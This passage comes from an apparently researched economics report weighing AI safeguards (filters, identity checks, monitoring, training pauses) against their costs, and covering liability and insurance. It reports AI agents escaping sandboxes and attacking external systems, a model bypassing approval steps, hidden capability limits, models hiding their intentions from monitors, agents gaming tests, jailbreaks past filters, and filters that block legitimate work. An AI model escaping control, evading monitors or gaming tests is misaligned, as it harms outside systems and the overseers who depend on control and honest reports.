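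Slow growth also limited the possible damage. If the Swedish software had missed many cancers, the researchers would have found out after using it on about 53,000 women in one region, not on a whole country. These six cases don't establish that speed causes harm, though, because the organisations that expanded slowly also measured their results most carefully.

### Why famous cases can't show how common net harm is

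All six cases are well known because something went very wrong or because someone paid for good measurements. Suppose a government runs 1,000 automated systems and ten of them do enough damage to make the news. The other 990 might all be useful, or 400 of them might do slightly more harm than good without anyone noticing. The public would hear about the same ten scandals either way, so no one could tell from the scandals whether 1% or 41% of the systems are harmful.

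Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this problem, because incident databases leave out the systems that worked. Even the recorded cases are hard to compare. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often disagree about how severe the same incident was. A better estimate would come from auditing a random sample from a complete list of the systems in use, including those nobody has complained about.

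Even a reliable count of harmful systems would not show whether automation produces a net gain. If 999 government systems each gained A$1 million and the thousandth was Robodebt, 99.9% of the systems would be beneficial, but the government would still have lost about A$115 million overall.

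## Which safeguards reduce harm, and what benefits do they cost?

Stopping Robodebt in that last example would have been worth more than the other 999 systems' combined gains. But nobody knows in advance which system will go wrong, so a safeguard usually has to cover all 1,000. At A$1.2 million per system, it would cost A$1.2 billion, more than Robodebt lost.

AI companies have the same difficulty, because most of their users mean no harm and the safeguards affect them too. The companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, verify some users' identities, monitor use and restrict what agents can access. They combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. Banks, software makers and governments can add protection that doesn't depend on the model.

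### Training a model to refuse

During training, developers show a model dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the model can learn to decline dangerous requests that developers didn't anticipate. But it often has to judge a request from the text alone. A worried parent and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how many tablets are fatal, so the model will sometimes help the poisoner or refuse to help the parent.

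People can also word a request so that the model complies despite its training, which researchers call a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Most novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology experiment said that models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

Training also affects what agents try to do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than the previous version to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But it still sometimes bypassed approval steps, so in addition to training, developers need controls that work when the model misbehaves.

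### Filters on requests and answers

A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks the conversation and intervenes when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict filters. When a filter triggers, an older, less capable model answers instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

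Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that a harmful request would have to look very innocent to get through. They blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The broad filter let programmers and lawyers use Fable 5 while biologists waited.

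In August, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, Anthropic found in its own tests that the filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the older model. Most of the requests no longer diverted concerned everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical care. In the next version, Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filters interrupted the average programming session about 60% less often, partly because a policy change now lets users ask the model to look for software flaws.

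These figures suggest that the first filters blocked much legitimate work. They don't show how much protection Anthropic gave up to allow that work, because neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the new filters miss. Anthropic does report that outside testers found no critical-severity jailbreak in the Fable 5.1 cybersecurity filters.

Benchmarks offer another way to measure how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Some of the five-point gap could be due to chance, but Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lower Fable's scores.

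A filter does more damage when users don't know about it, because they may take a weakened answer for the model's best instead of trying another tool. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on its help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible after open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected.

### When is it worth blocking innocent people?

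Suppose users send a model a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones.

Harmful requests blocked: 1,000 × 99% = 990

Legitimate requests blocked: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

The filter is right 99% of the time, but about ten of every eleven requests it blocks are legitimate. If each of the 9,990 wrongly blocked requests costs the user £2 in lost time or a worse answer, the filter costs £19,980. It breaks even if the harmful requests it stops would have caused an average of about £20 of harm each.

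Many harmful requests cause no loss. But if one in 10,000 led to a loss of £1 million, the average loss per harmful request would be £100, and the filter would be well worth having. If four in five of the people it blocked got the same help from another company's model, however, the filter would prevent only £20 of harm per request and would roughly break even.

Whether to make a filter stricter is a separate decision, because catching the last few harmful requests sacrifices the most benefit. The final column below gives the average harm per request at which each setting becomes better than the one above it.

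| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 100 | 999 | £2, compared with no filter |
| Medium: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 10 | 9,990 | £200 |
| Wide: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 10% | 1 | 99,900 | £20,000 |

At £100 of harm per request, the narrow filter is best, though the medium one is still better than nothing. The wide filter makes sense only for extreme risks. If each harmful biology request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe that cost £100 billion, the average harm would be £100,000 per request and the wide filter would be justified. At one in ten million, it wouldn't be. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people can disagree about whether Anthropic was right to block almost all of biology even if they agree about everything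 else.

### Checking who is asking

Identity checks can distinguish between people whose requests look the same. For example, a scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the germ it protects against, and a filter can't determine her purpose from the request alone. An AI company that has checked her employer and laboratory can give her a model with looser filters.

Anthropic has two such programmes, developed with the US government, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. They are a form of staged access, in which a small group gets a model's riskiest abilities before anyone else. Mythos 5.1 went first to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic planned to add others in the United States and abroad.

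Researchers still waiting for access miss out on some of the benefits. In August, two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic described it as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what those researchers were missing. Nearly half of the proteins the model designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%, so a laboratory without it might have to make and test three to five times as many designs to get the same number of successes. The wait is likely to be longest for researchers in poorer countries and at small institutions, who are harder for an American company to vet.

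Checks also fail when someone uses another person's account, as the activist in Anthropic's cyberattack report did, or when a vetted person turns out to have bad intentions.

### Monitoring, computing costs and privacy

Filters check one conversation at a time, and a persistent user can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Monitoring accounts and suspending them after three blocked requests cuts that chance to about 3%, provided the user can't simply open another account, which identity checks make harder.

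Looking for patterns of misuse over days or weeks usually means keeping records of what people wrote, which hospitals, banks and law firms may not accept. Anthropic's answer is to store the records on computers the customer controls, where software scans them for misuse and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it looks weaker when the customer's managers are behind the misuse.

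Developers also monitor their own models during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't determine within another 30 minutes whether the alarm is false, they should stop the model.

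OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A project that spends $10 million running models would therefore spend about $2 million on monitoring. If the project had a 1% chance of a serious accident and monitoring halved that chance, the accident would have to cost at least $400 million for the monitoring to pay for itself.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring depends partly on models reasoning honestly in writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes earlier OpenAI research that found the technique "does not eliminate all misbehavior" and can lead a model to hide its intentions.

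### Restricting what agents can reach

Limiting an agent's access can reduce the damage it does, even when the agent can't be trusted. Developers run untested agents in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet and important systems. A business can let its agents draft payments but not send them, or have the agents work on a copy of a database.

Much of the benefit lost to safeguards is convenience, since an agent that needs permission for every step saves less time. Companies can limit this loss by reserving the strictest controls for the most serious uses. In an afternoon, a ten-person firm could complete most of the first steps that Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest for smaller organisations in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*: making one executive responsible for AI, listing where the organisation uses it, ranking those uses by risk and making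 sure a person can override the system when the consequences are serious.

### Why adding layers can achieve little

Safeguards, like the paired AI reviewers discussed earlier, multiply protection only if they fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1%. Even a small overlap in what they miss undoes most of that gain. If 2% of attackers know a way past all three, and the failures are independent for everyone else, about 2.1% of attacks succeed, 21 times as many as if all failures were independent. A fourth safeguard that the same 2% could also defeat would lower the rate only to 2.01%, so the company would do better to find something that stops those attackers.

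Safeguards from one company are likely to share weaknesses. The company may use the same definition of a dangerous request and similar examples for both its refusal training and its filters, so a request that gets past one will often get past the other. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. They could respond much faster than people, but a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's weaknesses.

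### OpenAI's two pauses in training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it isolated programs written by models, added barriers to internet access and extended its monitoring. OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays". Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

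The new barriers lasted about a month. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a model working on an information-search task got through a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

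OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it can now halt a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output also stops if the control system goes down. The company does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to escape.

The second escape seems to have been far smaller than the first, which involved thousands of agents. That is some evidence that the first pause helped, though the extent of the September problem is uncertain. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI has also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia or exposed ChatGPT users'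 private images.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the pauses cost, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Together they lasted about 25 days. If they delayed by that long an improvement that would have raised Americans' consumer surplus from AI by 5%, the loss was:

5% × $183 billion × 25/365 = about $630 million

The pauses would then have been worthwhile only if they prevented at least $630 million of harm. A single serious attack on a hospital system or a bank could cause more harm than that, but a few stray chatbot queries would cause far less. The true delay may have been shorter, because engineers could do other work during the pauses, or longer, because some projects stayed on hold after the pauses ended.

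The leading companies disagreed about whether pausing was necessary. The Next Web reported that days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause as long as its existing safeguards held.

### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

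Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write the code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, blocking this jailbreak prevented almost no harm, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

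The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale gives a low score to a jailbreak that only provides what weaker models already offer. Such a standard could have prevented much of the disruption in June.

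Users lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the best model they could still use, which is much less than the full value of AI. If two million people valued that difference at $1 a day each, 19 days without Fable 5 cost them $38 million. Losing Mythos 5 could also have made people less safe, because the organisations that lost it were using it to defend computer systems.

The government's reasons are harder to assess because it did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Officials may have known of dangers that Anthropic's account leaves out. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. It was also unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions, according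 to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

That uncertainty can also reduce a model's benefits, since a business that could lose access overnight has a reason to build on a weaker model. Other companies have faced it too. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, companies briefed on a new federal framework still didn't know how long a government review would take.

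### Why access limits weaken with time

Restrictions on one model matter less once other models can do the same things. Francis (2026) points out that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a week after Fable 5 returned. K3 performed similarly on benchmarks, and anyone can download it.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models why it gets harder over time to keep AI capabilities from spreading. In the model, each government, company or criminal group compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. Better chips, better algorithms and shared knowledge lower that cost every year, so more of them find the capability worth acquiring. The authorities must then stop a growing number of them, and may eventually be unable to keep up, even if the rules never change.

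In an example with invented numbers, the cost of reproducing a dangerous capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, matching one estimate of how fast algorithms become more efficient. Each fall triples the number of untrustworthy groups willing to pay, while the authorities can monitor 50 groups.

| Year | Cost to reproduce | Groups willing to pay | Groups willing to pay if controls triple the cost |
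|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | $300 million | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | $100 million | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | $33 million | 108 | 36 |
| 4 | $11 million | 324 | 108 |

Without controls, the number of groups with the capability passes 50 in year 3. If export controls on chips triple the cost of the capability, they delay that point by one year. A tenfold increase would delay it by about two years, and a hundredfold increase by only about four. The authorities could also gain a year by finding a way to watch 150 groups for the same money, which is why Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of groups rises.

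Copying makes the cost of building capable models fall faster. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gets some of the same ability without repeating all the research. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power. Anthropic has made distillation harder, but its changes will also break some customers' software.

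### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

When a developer publishes an open-weight model such as K3, it gives away the numbers that make the model work. In Sytsma's terms, one company pays the cost of acquisition for everyone else, leaving them only the cost of running the model. Users can alter the model to undo its refusal training. They can also avoid filters, account suspensions and monitoring, because the developer no longer controls the computers the model runs on. If someone later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can't take back the copies.

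The main argument for restricting open weights is that a mistake would be permanent, and the possible losses are large enough that even a small probability matters. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers, the company could respond by adding a filter and loosen it when it had a better one.

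Supporters of open models argue that most of the benefit comes from people no company would think to vet. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* finds preliminary evidence that open models could give the US military a wider choice of suppliers, better cybersecurity and more innovation. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings. Neither a government order nor a change in company policy can switch it off, which would have mattered to Fable 5's users in June.

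Both arguments depend on what is already available. Holding back a model that is no more dangerous than K3 sacrifices its benefits and prevents little harm, while releasing the first model that can guide a novice through making a virus could add enormous harm. Benchmarks can't show which kind a new model is, since K3 could match Fable 5 at programming and still be much less useful to a weapon maker. It would make more sense to test each dangerous ability separately and compare the results with the best open models and an internet search.

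Defenders also have to use the time that a restriction gives them. Sytsma recommends using it to control access to the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI has become cheap. For a biological weapon, those include materials and laboratory equipment, so a supplier that checks its customers can still stop someone who has an unrestricted model.

### Protection outside the AI system

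OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have better AI than most attackers. Organisations can use this time to fix security flaws, and OpenAI urges governments to make companies secure their systems before the window closes. OpenAI sells AI to defenders and would profit from this, but the advice is sound. A hospital that has installed an update is safe from attacks on the flaw it fixes, whichever model the attacker uses. Fixing flaws takes staff time and interrupts services, including at many organisations that criminals would never have attacked.

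Governments can also prepare for serious incidents. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that officials and AI companies rehearse their response together and plan for different emergencies. It presents this as an alternative to heavy regulation, and warns that a disaster could set AI back for decades, just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Rehearsals sacrifice little benefit compared with delaying a model, and they would help with accidents as well as attacks.

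Banks can also reduce fraud by delaying suspicious payments. Say a bank handles 100,000 large payments a month to people its customers have never paid before, and 100 of them are scams averaging £3,000. Holding each payment for a day gives victims time to think or to ring the relative who supposedly needs bail money. If 30% of them cancel, the delay saves £90,000. It also inconveniences 99,900 honest customers, so it is worthwhile if a day's wait costs them less than about 90p each on average.

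For most people it probably does, but someone whose house purchase falls through because the deposit arrived late could lose thousands, so the bank needs a quick way to release urgent payments. Extending the delay to all 10 million of the bank's monthly payments would be a mistake. If the longer list of delayed payments included no more scams, the delay would have to cost customers less than a penny each to be worth it.

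The delay works equally well against a cloned voice, a chatbot running on a stolen account and a fraudster who doesn't use AI. It can also stop some scams that get past every filter, because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous request.

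## Do those who cause AI harm pay for it, and does that affect safety and adoption?

A bank gains little from delaying a suspicious payment if the customer would bear the loss from a scam. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 each, which gives them a financial reason to stop the payments. No comparable rule covers most of the harm that AI causes.

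### Why paying for part of the harm leads to too little safety

Suppose a company's AI agents could cause an accident that would cost other people £10 million, but the company has only £2 million in assets, so no court could make it pay for more than a fifth of the harm. The table compares four levels of annual spending on safety, with all costs in millions of pounds.

| Safety spending | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
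|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.94 |

The company does best by spending £100,000, while society would be best off if the company spent £400,000. Spending the lower amount leaves society £400,000 a year worse off. A company that had to pay for all the harm would spend £400,000. It wouldn't spend £900,000, because the last £500,000 would prevent only £300,000 of expected harm.

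Even a rich company can avoid paying for harm if victims can't prove what happened. Someone who loses money to an AI-written phishing email rarely knows which model wrote it. Businesses that use AI also have an incentive to underspend on preventing mistakes when their customers bear the cost.

Even if AI developers paid for all the harm their products cause, they would still have too little reason to do safety research. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that once a company publishes a safety discovery, its rivals can use it for free.

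Liability can also reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells businesses access to its model so they can build their own products on it. The developer can pass on the cost of liability through higher fees, and lower profits can leave both the developer and the businesses with less to invest in safety. Higher fees may discourage some risky uses, but if careful and careless businesses pay the same fee, the careful ones get no reward.

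### When liability blocks useful products

A developer rarely receives all the benefits of its product either. A diagnostic tool might bring £5 million a year in benefits after running costs, with £1 million going to the company and the rest to patients and hospitals. If the tool also causes £1.5 million a year in expected harm, society still gains £3.5 million. But if the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose £500,000 a year and withdraw the tool. If it paid for half, it would make £250,000 a year and keep selling it. A public fund could compensate victims for the other half.

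The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that American law has limited liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media. These examples don't prove that the technologies needed the protection, and the vaccine waiver came with a federal compensation programme. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial interest in AI companies, warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that holding developers responsible for users' crimes could leave only the largest companies able to build AI.

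### Gans's model of attackers and defenders

Gans (2026), in *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI*, studies AI that helps both sides of a cyberattack. Developers sell the same service to productive users, attackers and defenders at the same price. A company would have to do this if it couldn't tell them apart, since an attacker and a defender may both ask it to find a flaw in the same program.

Raising the price of AI makes both attackers and defenders use less of it. If each side cuts back from 1,000 agents to 500, the attacker is as likely to succeed as before, but the two sides use half as much computing power. In Gans's model, this leaves the target better off and doesn't change the attacker's profit. But some productive users can no longer afford the service.

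Liability also gives targets that expect compensation less reason to defend themselves. Suppose a business could lose £1 million in an attack, and spending £100,000 on defence would cut the chance of that loss from 30% to 10%. The defence prevents £200,000 of expected losses, so it is worth buying. But if the developer had to repay 80% of any loss, the defence would save the business only £40,000, and the business wouldn't buy it. Expected losses from attacks would then be £300,000 instead of £100,000.

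The best level of liability balances these effects. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), liability can improve welfare even when it increases harm, because the resources it saves can be worth more than the extra damage. If attackers' and defenders' access stays fixed and a single company sells a worthwhile service, partial liability can be justified but full liability never is. With enough productive users, the best level of liability can be zero.

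Guardrails that stop attacks without hindering productive users change the answer. When competition is strong, society is better off if every developer has them, but each developer has an incentive to remove its own if liability is too low. In the model, a law requiring all developers to have guardrails makes liability unnecessary. Real safeguards are less precise, as Anthropic's early biology filters showed.

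The argument against full compensation is strongest for companies that can choose how well to defend themselves, and much weaker for a child shown in a fake sexual image, who could not have taken precautions against it. Courts can also award less to victims who failed to take reasonable precautions, which would give businesses a reason to keep protecting themselves.

Releasing a model to defenders first can justify more liability. In Gans's *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attackers have no access during the early period, so stronger incentives can work without helping them. But a long early period also delays the benefits to everyone else.

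Chen and Hua conclude in *The Economic Journal* that when an AI product could cause a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, making its developer pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can improve welfare. The extra liability discourages the developer from giving the product too much autonomy. However, when research could specifically reduce the risk of catastrophe, liability can't produce the ideal result, and regulation can work better.

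### Can market prices keep AI agents in line?

Gans's attackers are people, but AI agents can also cause losses by neglecting their assigned work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose agents divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agents value both their company's profits and their score on the unauthorised task.

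Market prices restrain these agents to some extent. When agents do less useful work, companies need fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, so agents have a stronger reason to do it.

Neglect also makes a disaster affecting every company more likely. If there were a 10% chance of losing half of all output, useful work would bring in 5% less on average, but the agents' test scores would be unaffected. Gaming tests would then be more attractive relative to useful work, which would raise the risk further. The economy could end up in a good state, with little neglect and high profits, or in a bad one.

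Each company ignores the risk its agents create for others, so in Pinter's basic model companies can invest too much in AI. But in an example with two industries, one invests too little, and a tax on AI in the wrong industry reduces welfare. Spending more to check agents doesn't always help, because it can raise wages and make useful AI work less profitable. But moving money from AI capacity to checking can help.

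Pinter asked AI models to suggest realistic values for the basic model, and their central estimates implied little neglect. This is weak evidence because the values were guesses. Prices also restrain agents only if the agents care about their company's profits, and a coding agent trained only to pass tests might not respond to wages at all.

### Allegations against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and wants the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, held personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The state's attorney general has also been looking at possible criminal charges, Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without third-party guardrails, according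 to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, and the suits cite the attack on Hugging Face.

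The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The campaign group Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

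Private plaintiffs have also filed dozens of suits. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

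These claims have not been proven. Even if the plaintiffs win, the damages won't measure ChatGPT's net effect, because people have no reason to sue if its responses dissuaded them from suicide or encouraged them to see a doctor.

The suits may already have affected safety. OpenAI released its version for teenagers two months after Florida sued, although parents and the press were also pressuring the company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The size of that settlement gives other technology companies a reason to act before a trial.

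### What courts have decided, and the law in the EU and the US

A few courts have ruled on liability for AI harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a fare. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

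Two other rulings let lawsuits continue without finding that the company had caused the harm. In one, a US judge allowed wrongful-death claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed by treating its chatbot as a product, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026). In the other, a judge refused to pause or transfer a suit by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

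The EU dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. But its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. People injured by a defective product won't have to show that its maker was careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not purely financial losses such as those from bad investment advice.

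The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly rely on state consumer protection and injury law. In a negligence case, they must usually show that a company failed to take reasonable care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should instead treat advanced AI like blasting and other unusually dangerous activities, where the operator pays for accidents even if it was careful. In September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

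Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability imposed after harm occurs is inadequate and partly counterproductive, since society depends on developers to discover the risks. A company that tests for dangers and finds one may create evidence that victims can later use against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

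It is hard to choose a single liability rule for AI in medicine. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best rule depends on what the records reveal about who caused an injury. Developers can influence those records by how they design their systems. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that increasing doctors' liability can make them use AI either more or less, depending on how much liability they already face.

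### What insurers cover, exclude and charge for

Insurance could help companies pay for harm that exceeds their assets, but many insurers are wary of AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business liability policies. A company whose policy has such an exclusion may not be covered if its chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions.

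Some specialised insurance is available. The voice company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The paper suggests charging for each use of an agent and adding a premium that depends on how hard the work is to check. An insurer with access to the agent's records could spot near misses and insist on changes.

The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that cyber insurance rates are falling while insurers tighten limits and exclusions, raise deductibles and demand better security, so prices don't show how worried insurers are. Large companies can afford the security staff and paperwork needed for good cover, but a manufacturer with 30 employees may have to bear any loss itself.

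Failures that affect every user of a model at once, as in the earlier hospital example, are especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million to an AI error. Expected claims are £10 million a year. If the errors are independent, £20 million will be enough to pay every claim in about 99.8% of years. If the same error hits all the companies, claims that year will total £1 billion.

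| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Money the insurer holds ready | £20 million | £1 billion |
| Yearly cost of holding it, at 5% | £1 million | £50 million |
| Premium per company | £11,000 | £60,000 |

The premium is more than five times as high, although the average loss is the same. Insurers also lack data on AI disasters. A later section discusses how analysts price events that have never happened.

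Simultaneous failures may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) argues that progress removes errors specific to one case faster than errors that many models share, so a growing share of the remaining failures will happen together. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) argues that because a market crash hurts all of an AI financial adviser's clients at once, making developers cover those losses would turn them into insurers of something they can't control.

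### Trust is falling while use grows

Without reliable insurance or compensation, customers have to judge the risks themselves. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose an AI bookkeeping tool costs £20 a year and does £50 worth of work. Half of the tools on sale are safe, and the other half make mistakes that cost the user £80. Someone who could identify a safe tool would gain £30, but someone who picks at random loses £10 on average:

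£50 − £20 − (0.5 × £80) = −£10

If customers couldn't tell safe AI products from unsafe ones, they would avoid both. A careful developer also couldn't charge more for safety, so it would have little reason to pay for it. Independent test results could help, as could insurance, if safer products cost less to insure.

So far, distrust has not stopped AI from spreading. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG report *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In 17 countries with earlier data, trust had fallen since before ChatGPT appeared, while use had risen. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, up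 from 31%.

Nguyen's estimates showed that American use kept growing in 2026, and the states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the US chatbot market.

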